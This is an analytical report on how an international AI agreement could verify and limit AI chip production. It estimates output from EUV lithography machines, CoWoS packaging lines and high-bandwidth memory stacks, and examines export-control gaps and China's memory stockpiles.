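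Electricity use is also an imperfect guide to how many wafer passes a machine has made. ASML reports that the energy an EUV machine uses for each pass has fallen by 57 per cent since 2018, so a monitor who read the power meter without knowing the machine's version could be wrong by a factor of two. The register's upgrades entry therefore matters for interpreting electricity readings as well as for estimating speed.

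Retiring lithography machines needs more care than retiring chips. Baker proposes that inspectors watch old hardware being destroyed, with the alternative of storing chips until they are obsolete. Storage wouldn't work for lithography machines because they stay useful for too long. About 95 per cent of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and nearly all of its PAS 5500 machines, a model from the early 1990s, are still running. A stored EUV machine could be used to break the agreement decades later, so monitors would have to see it taken apart.

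### How many chips one machine could make

A register of machines implies a limit on chip output, and the arithmetic is short:

wafers per year = exposures per hour × running hours per year ÷ EUV exposures per wafer

dies per year = wafers per year × good dies per wafer

A die is one rectangle of finished circuit, and an H100 contains a single large one. ASML rates its current standard model, the NXE:3800E, at 220 wafers an hour, counting each pass of a wafer through the machine as one. Fabs often run more slowly because difficult patterns need more light. Suppose a machine manages 180 exposures an hour, runs 75 per cent of the time and must expose each wafer 20 times. These three figures are illustrative assumptions in a plausible range for advanced processors.

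The machine runs for 6,570 of the 8,760 hours in a year and makes about 1.18 million exposures. At 20 exposures per wafer, that is enough for about 59,000 wafers.

A 300-millimetre wafer holds a little over 60 complete dies of about 800 square millimetres, close to the size of the H100's. If about two thirds of them work, each wafer yields 43 good dies, and one machine's exposures are enough for about 2.5 million of these dies a year.

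The result moves a good deal with the inputs.

| Case | Exposures per hour | Running time | EUV exposures per wafer | Wafers per year | Good large dies per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 180 | 75% | 20 | 59,000 | 2.5 million |
| More complex process | 180 | 75% | 25 | 47,000 | 2.0 million |
| Previous model at rated speed | 160 | 75% | 20 | 53,000 | 2.3 million |
| Current model at rated speed | 220 | 75% | 20 | 72,000 | 3.1 million |
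| Cautious ceiling | 220 | 90% | 15 | 116,000 | 5.0 million |

A monitor who wants an upper limit has to use something like the bottom row, because a violator would choose the simplest process it could and run the machine hard. That limit is about twice the illustrative estimate, which leaves a lot of room for undeclared production. Operating logs would reduce that room. With a trustworthy count of exposures, the monitor would not have to guess the machine's speed or running time, and only the exposures per wafer and the yield would remain uncertain.

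The register should record each machine's speed as measured on site, because ASML's own figures for rated speed differ. Its annual report gives 220 wafers an hour for the NXE:3800E in the product pages and 230 in the interview with its chief executive. With the other inputs as in the illustration, that difference amounts to about 140,000 dies a year per machine.

High-NA machines complicate the calculation further. The latest model is slower than a standard machine, at 175 wafers an hour, but one of its exposures can replace two or three standard ones. Adding one to a fab reduces the number of standard exposures each wafer needs, so the fab's other EUV machines can process more wafers. For a fab with both types, a monitor would have to work out the maximum output of the whole line, layer by layer.

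### One machine matters, and the total is far too high

At the illustrative rate, a single machine prints enough for 100,000 H100-sized dies in about two weeks. Under the assumptions in the MIRI draft, 100,000 H100s could exceed its training limit in less than three hours. So an error of one machine in a register of several hundred could matter a great deal to the agreement, even though it would be less than half a per cent.

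One machine can't do this by itself, though. It needs DUV machines for the other layers, etching and deposition tools, a supply of masks, and a team that can make them work together. The danger is an extra machine in a working fab that is short of EUV capacity. Such a fab would also need up to six months to turn blank wafers into chips, so for a state with a working EUV line, the breakout time for a modest stock of chips depends far more on production time than on the number of machines.

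The machines' combined capacity poses the opposite problem, because it is far larger than AI chip sales. The 86 standard EUV machines that ASML counted as sold in 2024 and 2025 could print almost 220 million large dies a year at the illustrative rate. In theory, that is more than ten times all the AI chips ever sold by the end of 2025, which came to about 20 million H100-equivalents.

Most EUV machines don't make AI processors. Memory makers buy them too, and use them to print more layers in each generation of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. ASML's 2025 system sales, counting machines of all types, were €16.1 billion for logic chips and €8.4 billion for memory. Because the big manufacturers make logic and memory in separate fabs, a monitor could use the register's site entries to exclude memory fabs from the limit on processors. The agreement would still have to cover memory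 fabs, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI processors use, is a form of DRAM.

Epoch AI estimates that the big American designers of AI chips accounted for only about 12 per cent of advanced logic wafers in 2025. If the illustrative machine followed that average, it would print about 300,000 AI dies a year out of a possible 2.5 million. The foundry could double its output of AI chips by raising their share to 24 per cent, without buying, moving or upgrading any machines, so the register would not change. Even a perfect log of exposures would look the same unless it also recorded which product was on each wafer, which chip designers would regard as a secret.

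A register is therefore much better evidence of what a state could not have made than of what it did make. A country with no EUV machines has not printed any chips with EUV, which is useful to know because most countries have none.

A register of EUV machines would be less useful for a treaty between the United States and China. ASML's EUV machines are in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and other friendly states, so the register would show the capacity behind Nvidia's and Google's chips. It would reveal almost nothing about China, whose fabs print their advanced chips with DUV. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that China's own EUV effort had produced a prototype but no chips by August 2026. An American negotiator would presumably also ask for a register of DUV immersion machines, which print through a film of water and produce the finest DUV patterns.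 ASML alone has the capacity to build about 130 of these in 2026, and they make many kinds of ordinary chips, so that register would be longer and would give an even looser limit on AI chip output.

### Capping sales

An agreement could cap the number of EUV machines that ASML sells each year, which would slow the growth of the fleet but not shrink it. Since the machines last for decades, capping sales at the 2026 rate would still add about 65 a year. To keep capacity level, the agreement would have to stop sales or require owners to scrap an old machine for every new one.

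Upgrades would undermine a cap that counted only machines. In 2025 ASML upgraded so many machines in customers' fabs to the specification of the NXE:3800E that a substantial part of its EUV revenue moved from new systems to work on installed ones. The NXE:3800E processes 220 wafers an hour and the previous model 160, so upgrading eleven of the older machines adds as much capacity as buying three new ones. Throughput will rise further, because ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source in 2025, and brighter light means faster exposures. A cap would have to limit the fleet's total exposures per hour and count each upgrade as a partial sale.

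A cap on EUV machine sales would mostly hurt people who have nothing to do with AI, because it would limit the supply of phones, laptops and memory along with AI chips. When capacity is short, the buyers who pay most get it first, and at present those are often AI companies. The cap might therefore reduce the supply of phones before it reduced the supply of AI chips.

### Withholding service

A sales cap does not affect machines already installed in fabs, but their owners still need parts, software and engineers. ASML earned €8.2 billion from service and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its revenue. Governments have already used this dependence. ASML's annual report describes American rules that limit the support US citizens and residents may give for equipment destined for advanced fabs in China, even when the equipment is not American. ASML also warns that new trade restrictions could further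 limit its ability to service machines for certain customers.

So refusing service has a precedent, and it doesn't require anyone to enter the fab. How quickly it would stop an EUV machine is less certain. ASML lists among its business risks that customers may do more of the servicing themselves or find other firms to do it. A large chipmaker with its own engineers and a stock of spare parts could probably keep its machines running for some time, at a falling speed, and could strip some to repair others. ASML's older machines have lasted a long time, but ASML has spent years redesigning obsolete parts for them, so their long lives don't settle how long an EUV machine would run without service.

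An agreement could prepare for this by including spare parts in the register. ASML reuses 90 per cent of the parts that come back from customers and its own factories, so parts already move in both directions and monitors could track them. A fab that ordered far more mirrors or light-source parts than its logged exposures would wear out might be building a reserve, or it might just be cautious after seeing what happened to Chinese fabs.

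Several governments could block the servicing of EUV machines, even though only ASML makes them. ASML buys most of its parts and modules from other companies, relies on single suppliers for some of them, and develops the optics with the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT. Germany or the United States could therefore obstruct maintenance even if the Dutch government wanted it to continue. An agreement that relied on continued service as a reward for good behaviour would need all three governments to keep allowing supply.

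### Remote shutdown

ASML may be able to disable its EUV machines remotely. In 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could do this to the machines in Taiwan if China invaded. This is a press report of a private assurance, and it does not establish whether disabling the machines would damage them or only stop them, or how long a skilled owner would need to undo it.

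ASML documents that its lithography systems depend on its own software, so the company could probably at least make an unsupported machine hard to use. A treaty would need proof, but a demonstration would be awkward because it would mean stopping a working line at TSMC or Samsung. Those companies might also object to a switch that a hacker or a hostile government could find. A state that planned to seize a fab would first disconnect the machines from outside networks, but this would at least interrupt the operating logs and give the monitors some warning.

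## What can be counted at the foundry and the packaging plant?

A register of EUV machines gives an upper limit on output, but that limit is many times higher than what fabs make for AI. The actual output is recorded in the production records of the foundry and the packaging plant. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending inspectors into chip factories to establish how many chips each one makes and whether the chips follow any agreed hardware rules.

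### What the foundry knows

A designer such as Nvidia sends the foundry a finished layout, and the foundry prepares the masks from it. A leading-edge processor needs dozens of masks, which together cost tens of millions of dollars and can print only that design. So the foundry knows from the start which design each wafer carries and which customer ordered it.

Monitors could inspect each new set of masks once, looking for the matrix-multiplying circuits that set AI chips apart from phone chips and for HBM connections along the edges of the die. If the masks were for an AI chip, every wafer printed with them would count as AI production. Few companies can afford to launch a large leading-edge processor, so the number of reviews each year should be manageable.

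Foundries already track wafers closely so they can find the causes of defects. Wafers travel through the fab in sealed boxes of 25, and the fab's software logs each wafer at each step. At the end, a test machine presses fine probes onto every die and records which dies work.

Suppose a customer orders 1,000 wafers of a die the size of the H100's, with 62 dies to a wafer. If 20 wafers break or fail during production, the other 980 carry 60,760 dies. If 41,000 of those pass the test, the foundry should have 19,760 rejects. The easiest way to cheat would be to record good dies as rejects, and overstating the failure rate by one percentage point would hide about 600 of them. Inspectors would have to retest a sample of the rejects or watch the foundry destroy them. A reject may still be useful, since Nvidia sells the H100 with some circuits switched off so that it can use dies with small defects.

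A foundry knows how many wafers it delivered but may not know how many dies worked, because some customers send finished wafers to an outside test company. The company named on an order also may not be the one that will use the chips. Broadcom and MediaTek place orders for processors that Google designed and will use, and a front company could hide a buyer who isn't allowed to order.

### Inside a CoWoS line

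CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of the work. In the original version, which *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes, the plant etches deep holes into a blank silicon wafer and fills them with copper. It then builds layers of fine wiring on top and adds tiny copper bumps. The finished piece is the interposer, the layer that connects the processor to its memory. It has no transistors, so it does no computing.

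Next, machines place tested processor dies and HBM stacks on the bumps, and an oven melts the solder to attach them. Resin fills the gaps and encases the dies. The plant turns the wafer over and grinds it down to about a tenth of a millimetre, which exposes the copper in the holes.

In the last stage, the plant adds larger solder bumps to the underside and cuts the wafer into separate units. It solders each unit to a substrate, a small circuit board that connects the chip to the server, and tests the finished package.

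TSMC's *CoWoS* describes two newer versions that change the connecting layer. One has wiring in polymer and copper, and the other embeds small silicon bridges in a moulded layer. TSMC has made the bridge version in volume since 2024 and recommends either version for packages too big for a single silicon interposer.

Before packaging, a monitor sees processor dies with no memory attached, and HBM stacks that could go to any customer. Once both are on one interposer, the product can only be an AI chip or a close relative, such as a processor for scientific computing. It's also large and sturdy enough to number, so the plant can engrave a code on the lid and link it to the wafer number and position of each die inside. A monitor who found the chip in a data centre years later could trace each die back to its wafer. Someone could replace an engraved lid, so the register should also store the electronic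 identifier that many processors carry on the die. A manufacturer could also add security features during packaging.

CoWoS lines also make chips that aren't AI chips. *谁在抢CoWoS？*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports forecasts that Nvidia's Vera and AMD's Venice, both general-purpose server processors (CPUs), will need at least 370,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027, about 14 per cent of expected demand. Nvidia's network switch chips use CoWoS too. None of these carries HBM, so a monitor can tell them from AI chips by looking at the finished package, but a simple count of CoWoS wafers would include them.

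### How much TSMC can package, and for whom

Most monthly capacity figures come from equipment suppliers and analysts. According to 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), equipment makers expect TSMC's CoWoS capacity to pass 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from a little over 30,000 in 2024 and above the 110,000 originally planned for 2026. They give a target of about 200,000 for 2027, which they regard as the low end, and optimists expect 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 2028 as the date for 260,000.

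TSMC forecasts growth of more than 80 per cent a year from 2022 to 2027, TrendForce reported in May. Starting from roughly 10,000 wafers a month in 2022, 80 per cent annual growth would give about 190,000 in 2027, so the suppliers' target for that year is in line with TSMC's public forecast.

Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive after an order, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. A monitor with access to the equipment makers' order books would therefore also know about an expansion more than half a year before it produced anything.

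Nvidia takes more than half of this year's capacity. 华尔街见闻 gives Morgan Stanley's forecasts, in wafers a year, for the whole industry, including packaging firms other than TSMC.

| Customer | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780,000 | 1,222,000 |
| Broadcom, including chips for Google | 300,000 | 484,000 |
| AMD | 130,000 | 530,000 |
| Amazon and its design partner | 88,000 | 126,000 |
| MediaTek, mainly for Google | 40,000 | 180,000 |
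| Others | 46,000 | 140,000 |
| Total | 1,384,000 | 2,682,000 |

These demand estimates are close to the reported bookings. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a report that Nvidia had reserved 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026. Nvidia's share of demand falls from 56 per cent to about 45 per cent in the 2027 forecast, mostly because AMD's share grows. More than half of AMD's 2027 wafers are for Venice, so its share of AI chips will grow much less than its share of packaging.

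The shortage of CoWoS packaging capacity would help monitors. On a full line, a secret order has to displace one from a paying customer, who will want to know why its chips are late. That check disappears when machines sit idle. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) quotes TSMC's chief executive describing capacity that way in July. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* carried reports that TSMC might raise its CoWoS prices by as much as a fifth. TrendForce (2026) reports that investors expect the shortfall to narrow from about 20 per cent to 10 per cent by the end of the year, and to ease further in 2027.

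### From wafers to chips

Turning packaging capacity into a number of chips takes one multiplication:

chips per month = interposer wafers per month × packages per wafer × packaging yield

TSMC says the largest single-silicon interposer is about 2,700 square millimetres, or 3.3 times the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, called a reticle. A 300-millimetre wafer has the area of 26 such interposers, about 70,700 square millimetres, but holds only about 16 because rectangles leave gaps at the edge of a circle. The yield is above 98 per cent, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*. So 130,000 wafers a month would give about 2 million packages a month (130,000 × 16 × 0.98).

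The number of packages per wafer falls quickly as packages get larger. TSMC now makes packages of 5.5 reticles, or about 4,500 square millimetres, and a wafer holds about ten of them.

| Product | Packages per wafer | Packages from 130,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Package of 5.5 reticles | 10 | 1.3 million |
| Package of 3.3 reticles | 16 | 2.0 million |
| Google's TPU v8t | 20 | 2.6 million |
| AMD's Venice CPU | 25 | 3.3 million |

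The first two rows are geometric estimates. The other two come from dividing forecast shipments by forecast wafers in the 华尔街见闻 article, so they already allow for failed packages. Depending on package size, the same plant could report 1.3 million packages in one month and 2.6 million in another without adding a machine. A bigger package usually holds more silicon and computes faster, so interposer wafer counts track total computing power more steadily than package counts. An agreement that capped packages would encourage designers to make each one larger.

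The conversion from CoWoS wafers to finished packages will keep changing. TSMC plans a package of 14 reticles with 20 HBM stacks for 2028, and a wafer would hold about four of those at best. To avoid wasting wafer area, TSMC is developing a process that uses large rectangular panels instead of wafers, with mass production in 2028 or 2029. A treaty annex that set limits in CoWoS wafers would be out of date within a few years.

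The formula gives about 12 million packages of the 3.3-reticle size for Nvidia's 780,000 wafers in 2026. The true number is lower because some of those wafers become CPUs and switch chips and some carry larger packages. A monitor could get within perhaps a third of the true number this way. That is far more accurate than the register of machines allows, but far too imprecise to detect a few thousand missing chips, which requires counting the packages themselves.

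### Work that goes elsewhere

Koopmanschap and Barten write that CoWoS has no alternative at comparable scale or yield. This is still true of any single rival, but together the rivals are no longer small. 华尔街见闻 expects ASE (a Taiwanese group that owns SPIL) to reach 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and the American firm Amkor 20,000, with 80,000 between them a year later. If TSMC has 130,000, its share at the end of 2026 is about 72 per cent, or 81 per cent if total industry capacity is only 160,000, as the bank UBS estimates. Both shares are well below the 90 per cent that Akimitsu gives.

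In 2023, Patel and colleagues noted that ASE and Amkor had to buy their interposers from a foundry such as Taiwan's UMC. Monitors could have used those sales to check what the packaging firms declared. This check is getting weaker because the packaging firms are concentrating on newer versions of CoWoS, which replace the silicon interposer with polymer wiring or a few small bridges.

TSMC has also shared the work on individual chips with other companies. By 2023 it had approved two outside firms to do the final assembly stage, according to AnandTech's *TSMC*. Wafers made in Arizona may also go to Taiwan for packaging. Each move between plants creates shipping papers, and moves across a border create customs records, which Wasil and colleagues suggest governments could use to follow AI hardware. Wafers or chips could go missing along the way, so monitors would need to record what leaves one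 plant and what arrives at the next. They would also need to issue the serial number at only one plant so that no chip gets two.

Intel's rival process, EMIB, replaces the interposer wafer with small silicon bridges set into the substrate under the edges of the dies. 华尔街见闻 reports that EMIB uses a third to a fifth as much silicon as CoWoS, costs 30 to 50 per cent less per chip, and has yields above 90 per cent. It also reports that Google has ordered EMIB for a coming TPU and that Nvidia plans to use it for a future generation. A monitor would miss all of these chips by counting only interposer wafers, and would need an inspector at Intel's plants as well as TSMC's to count finished packages.

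Samsung has a competing packaging process, I-Cube, and also makes processors and HBM, so it could build an entire AI chip in-house. Monitors would then have fewer companies to visit, but also fewer invoices between separate firms to compare.

The count is weakest in China, where JCET and SJ Semiconductor are among the firms expanding in advanced packaging, because records from Taiwan or South Korea don't cover their output. Packaging is also easier to copy than EUV lithography, since TSMC began making CoWoS in volume in 2012 and the wiring on an interposer is much coarser than the circuits of a modern processor. Chinese plants lack TSMC's volume and yield, and each failed package can waste good processor dies and expensive memory. But a drop in yield from 98 to 90 per cent only raises the loss from one package in fifty to one in ten, and a government that badly wanted the chips would accept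 that.

### Dies in storage

A fab can finish dies long before anyone packages them. Chip designers routinely keep some dies in stock to cover changes in demand, and dies are small and easy to store. At 43 good H100-sized dies per wafer, a million dies would take about 23,000 wafers, which would fit in a storeroom in about 930 boxes of 25.

Each B300 contains two large dies, so a million similar dies would make 500,000 chips of that kind. A packaging line that handles 10,000 wafers a month, the size of TSMC's whole CoWoS operation in 2022, could assemble them in a little over three months. The chips would also need about four million HBM stacks, which is a good reason to count memory separately. A state with a stockpile of dies and memory could therefore comply with every limit on finished chips, leave the agreement, and then assemble all 500,000. Huawei has already built AI chips around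 dies that TSMC made for another customer.

To prevent this, monitors would have to count dies as they leave testing and compare that count with the number the packaging plant uses. Suppose a plant begins the month with 50,000 dies, receives 400,000 and ends with 83,000, so it has used 367,000. If it ships 180,000 two-die chips, those account for 360,000 dies, and the other 7,000 should be in 3,500 failed packages. That is a failure rate of 1.9 per cent, which fits TSMC's reported yield. If inspectors find only 2,500 failed packages on the scrap shelf, 2,000 dies are missing, enough for 1,000 chips.

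Inspectors have to see the scrap, because a plant that reported only its yield could understate it and divert the unreported chips. At 130,000 wafers a month and 16 packages a wafer, one percentage point of yield equals about 250,000 chips a year.

### Chips without HBM or advanced packaging

Some AI chips never pass through a CoWoS line. Cerebras, an American company, makes each processor from a whole wafer and puts the memory on the processor. Groq, another American designer, also kept memory on the chip in its first processors, which the foundry GlobalFoundries made on a 14-nanometre process. Gaming cards, which can also run AI models, use ordinary memory and packaging.

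For these products, the foundry's masks, wafer records and test results are the only way to count production. Groq's example also shows that monitors can't watch only the few fabs with EUV machines. Chips with little memory of their own are harder to use for training the largest models, because developers have to spread a model over many more of them, so today they are less of a concern than a hidden stock of B300s.

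## What can be counted at the makers of high-bandwidth memory?

Nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) goes into AI chips. Without entering a processor fab, a monitor who knew how many stacks each maker had shipped, and to whom, could therefore work out the largest number of HBM-based AI chips anyone could build.

### From wafer to stack

HBM starts as ordinary DRAM. The maker prints the dies on a wafer, etches thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. These copper channels, called through-silicon vias, carry signals and power between layers. The maker then glues the wafer to a carrier, so that it doesn't break, and grinds it down to around 50 micrometres, thinner than most human hairs. After cutting the wafer up, it stacks eight or twelve dies on a base die, which manages traffic between the memory and the processor.

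One bad layer can ruin a stack. Dies crack and warp, bonds fail, and heat gets trapped in the middle. If each layer had a 97 per cent chance of being added successfully, 78 per cent of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 69 per cent of twelve-layer ones.

An inspector in a memory fab could also pick out the HBM wafers when the maker adds the copper channels, because ordinary DRAM for phones and laptops doesn't have them. Counting DRAM wafers before that step would reveal little, because the maker could still use them for either product. Kwon reports that SK Hynix switched some HBM capacity to ordinary DRAM this year when its newest product was delayed.

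Processors calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data, a problem that the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee named the "memory wall" in 1994. HBM eases it by exchanging data with the processor over thousands of wires at once. Huawei's Ascend 910C and 950PR AI chips both have 128 gigabytes of memory, but the 950PR moves data at half the speed, and Epoch AI thinks it uses a cheaper kind of memory. Huawei sells the 950PR for reading a user's prompt, which depends less on memory speed than writing the answer does.

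### Who makes it and what it costs

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make 97 per cent of HBM wafers, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). In the year to the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 64 per cent to 50 per cent, while Samsung's rose from 15 per cent to 33 per cent, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). Samsung gained share by moving early to the newest generation, HBM4. Because customers can move from one company to another within a year, monitors would need to be at all three.

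Outsiders can already see some of this trade. South Korea publishes exports by province, and Samsung and SK Hynix package their HBM in different provinces, so Bernstein could estimate each firm's sales. Kwon adds that 22 per cent of September's HBM exports went to Malaysia. But customs figures give only value and weight, and neither converts neatly into a number of stacks. Samsung's exports that month were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK Hynix's, which Bernstein took as a sign of newer products rather than a price four times as high.

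The number of chips a given quantity of HBM can supply depends on the design.

| Chip | Working stacks | Gigabytes per stack | Chips from a million stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 5 | 16 | 200,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 6 | 24 | 167,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8 | 24 | 125,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | 36 | 125,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 8 | 16 | 125,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, smaller version | 4 | 24 | 250,000 |

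A register should record both stacks and gigabytes. The H200 has only one more working stack than the H100 but 76 per cent more memory, and Epoch AI had to estimate the mix of the two chips to work out how much memory Nvidia had shipped.

HBM is usually the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the memory at $2,900, or about $360 a stack, and the processor dies at less than 15 per cent of the total. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 per cent of component spending for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon chips in early 2024 to 63 per cent at the end of 2025. Digital Today gives a range of 54 to 73 per cent for the later figure. Companies keep careful records of parts this expensive, which helps inspectors, but the price also makes the parts worth smuggling.

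### Counting China's stacks

China is the best test so far of what can be learned by counting stacks. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. A 910C takes eight stacks, so 13 million is enough for about 1.6 million chips.

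That figure is a ceiling, because it assumes that every stack went into a 910C and that no chip failed in packaging. Epoch AI later did a rough material balance, meaning that it set the known supply against the known uses:

- It assumed that 80 per cent of the stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei.
- Huawei's late-2024 and 2025 output was about 300,000 of the older 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 of the 910C. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks.
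- If one package in five failed, Huawei used 7.6 million stacks to make them.
- The 2.8 million left over would make about 280,000 more 910Cs.

By this estimate, Huawei's share of the stockpile was enough for about 1.2 million chips. If Huawei received 70 per cent of the stockpile instead of the assumed 80, it would have had 1.3 million fewer stacks, and the remainder would shrink by nearly half. An inspector with the sellers' invoices and the packaging plant's scrap records would not have to guess Huawei's share or the scrap rate.

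Patel and colleagues also forecast that the foreign memory would run out by the end of 2025 and that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than the 805,000 they counted for 2025. They expected China's own memory industry to produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of the 910C. With enough memory, China's fabs could have supplied processors for more than five million.

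Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company expects to make the same number.

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cheaper memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Foreign stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

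But only half of those chips, 750,000, carry HBM, slightly fewer than in 2025. So memory did limit Huawei as Patel and colleagues described, and Huawei responded by selling a chip without HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered that option and thought it unsuitable for leading models. The stockpile also lasted longer than they expected, partly because smuggled stacks replaced some of it. All of these figures are modelled, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it infers the quantity from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue.

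A monitor who counted AI chips only by their HBM would miss Huawei's 950PR. The chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so 750,000 of them would make up roughly 380,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Huawei this year, or over 40 per cent.

### Export controls and their gaps

The United States announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the controls apply to all of China and cover HBM along with equipment for DRAM and advanced packaging. The US government can restrict Samsung and SK Hynix because it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology.

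Critics think the controls came with too much warning. AI Frontiers notes that American officials had been signalling them for nine months, and Samsung's rush of shipments in the final month supplied more than half of China's 13 million stacks. A treaty would give even more warning, because governments would negotiate it over years. Monitors could partly make up for that by using the makers' past sales records to reconstruct how much HBM each state held when the agreement began.

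The rules also covered loose stacks but not HBM already attached to a chip. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly mounted Samsung's memory on very simple processors that fell below the limits, attaching it loosely enough that the buyer in China could remove it. Patel and colleagues thought publicity had ended this particular trade by September 2025. However, Wang, Xie and Patel (June 2026) reported in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that HBM was still reaching China through foreign offices and partner companies in third countries. Some of it travelled inside partly assembled modules that didn't count as finished AI chips.

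Other gaps concern the machines for making HBM. The rules exempt equipment firms based in Japan and the Netherlands. Those countries have their own controls, which still let older DUV machines go to China. According to Epoch AI, the rules cover the tools that deposit copper in the vertical channels of stacked dies, but not most of the machines that cut, align and bond the dies. They cover the tools that the American firm Lam Research makes for etching the channels, but not those of its Japanese rival Tokyo Electron.

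The strangest omission from Washington's trade blacklist is probably CXMT, China's leading memory maker, which was left off when 140 Chinese entities were added at the same time as the HBM controls. AI Frontiers attributes this to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which gets 45 per cent of its revenue from China. The Congressional Research Service recorded that CXMT could still buy American chipmaking equipment as of September 2025.

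### Where CXMT stands

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, with 10 per cent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but it makes very little HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 it used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. They expect nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, which would raise its share of the world's HBM wafers from 1 per cent to 12.

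The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation used in Nvidia's B200 and B300. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported in late October that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to start limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its output works, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. One of Reuters' unnamed sources said that in tests the product performed more like HBM3, the previous generation.

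CXMT has a commercial reason to limit its HBM production. Ordinary DRAM is so scarce that it currently earns higher margins than CXMT's HBM, and a wafer of it provides more than three times as much memory. The company's listing prospectus did not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect the government to push CXMT to make more HBM, because Chinese AI chip designers are short of memory. Reuters reported that Huawei and three others had raised their prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs rose.

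Outside estimates of China's HBM output differ widely. For 2026, Patel and colleagues forecast two million stacks from CXMT, while AI Frontiers' best guess for all Chinese makers was about seven million. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 Ascend chips with Chinese memory, at four stacks each, would mean just under one million stacks, not counting scrap or other customers. Part of the difference comes from yield. A wafer gives almost three times as many good stacks at SK Hynix's 70 per cent yield as at CXMT's 25 per cent. A treaty inspector who counted finished stacks as they left CXMT's plants could settle the question within a few months.

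The same low yield would make cheating easier. If a quarter of a plant's output works, falsely reporting 1 per cent of all output as scrap hides 4 per cent of the working output, compared with 1.4 per cent at a plant with a 70 per cent yield. So inspectors would need to check CXMT's rejects more thoroughly than SK Hynix's.

### Small, valuable and easy to store

A stack count provides much more information about AI than a register of EUV machines does, because it covers parts already made for AI chips. But stacks are far easier to hide than the machines, since each is about 11 millimetres square and less than a millimetre thick. All 13 million stacks that China collected would form a block of silicon of about one cubic metre and weigh less than three tonnes. The 8,000 stacks needed for a thousand B300s would take up less than a litre, not counting the protective trays, so inspectors will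 not find them by searching warehouses.

Monitors would do better to track stacks from the time they are made. A stack is useless until a packaging plant joins it to a processor, so the makers' monthly shipments should match what those plants receive, apart from declared inventory. Each stack also needs exactly one base die, so monitors can compare the number of stacks with the number of base dies. SK Hynix buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, so TSMC's sales should match SK Hynix's output. Samsung makes its own, so that check would rely on records from two parts of the same company. Each stack would need an identifier that inspectors can read after packaging, because the Taiwanese case showed that people can remove memory from one chip and attach it to another.

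Even a perfect count of HBM would be a better guide to the number of chips than to their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's HBM chips, and that the ratio will reach nine in 2028. Nvidia is reportedly considering as little as 192 gigabytes for its upcoming Rubin Ultra chip, after early reports of a terabyte. An agreement that capped HBM would give designers another reason to put less of it on each chip.

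## Which points should an agreement watch to count AI chips and limit their number?

If an agreement could monitor only one step of production, it should monitor advanced packaging, because that is the step where nearly every AI chip becomes a single object that can be numbered. The MIRI draft would eventually cover every step, but an inspectorate would need time to hire people and gain access, so it would have to add steps gradually. The best order depends on the agreement's aim.

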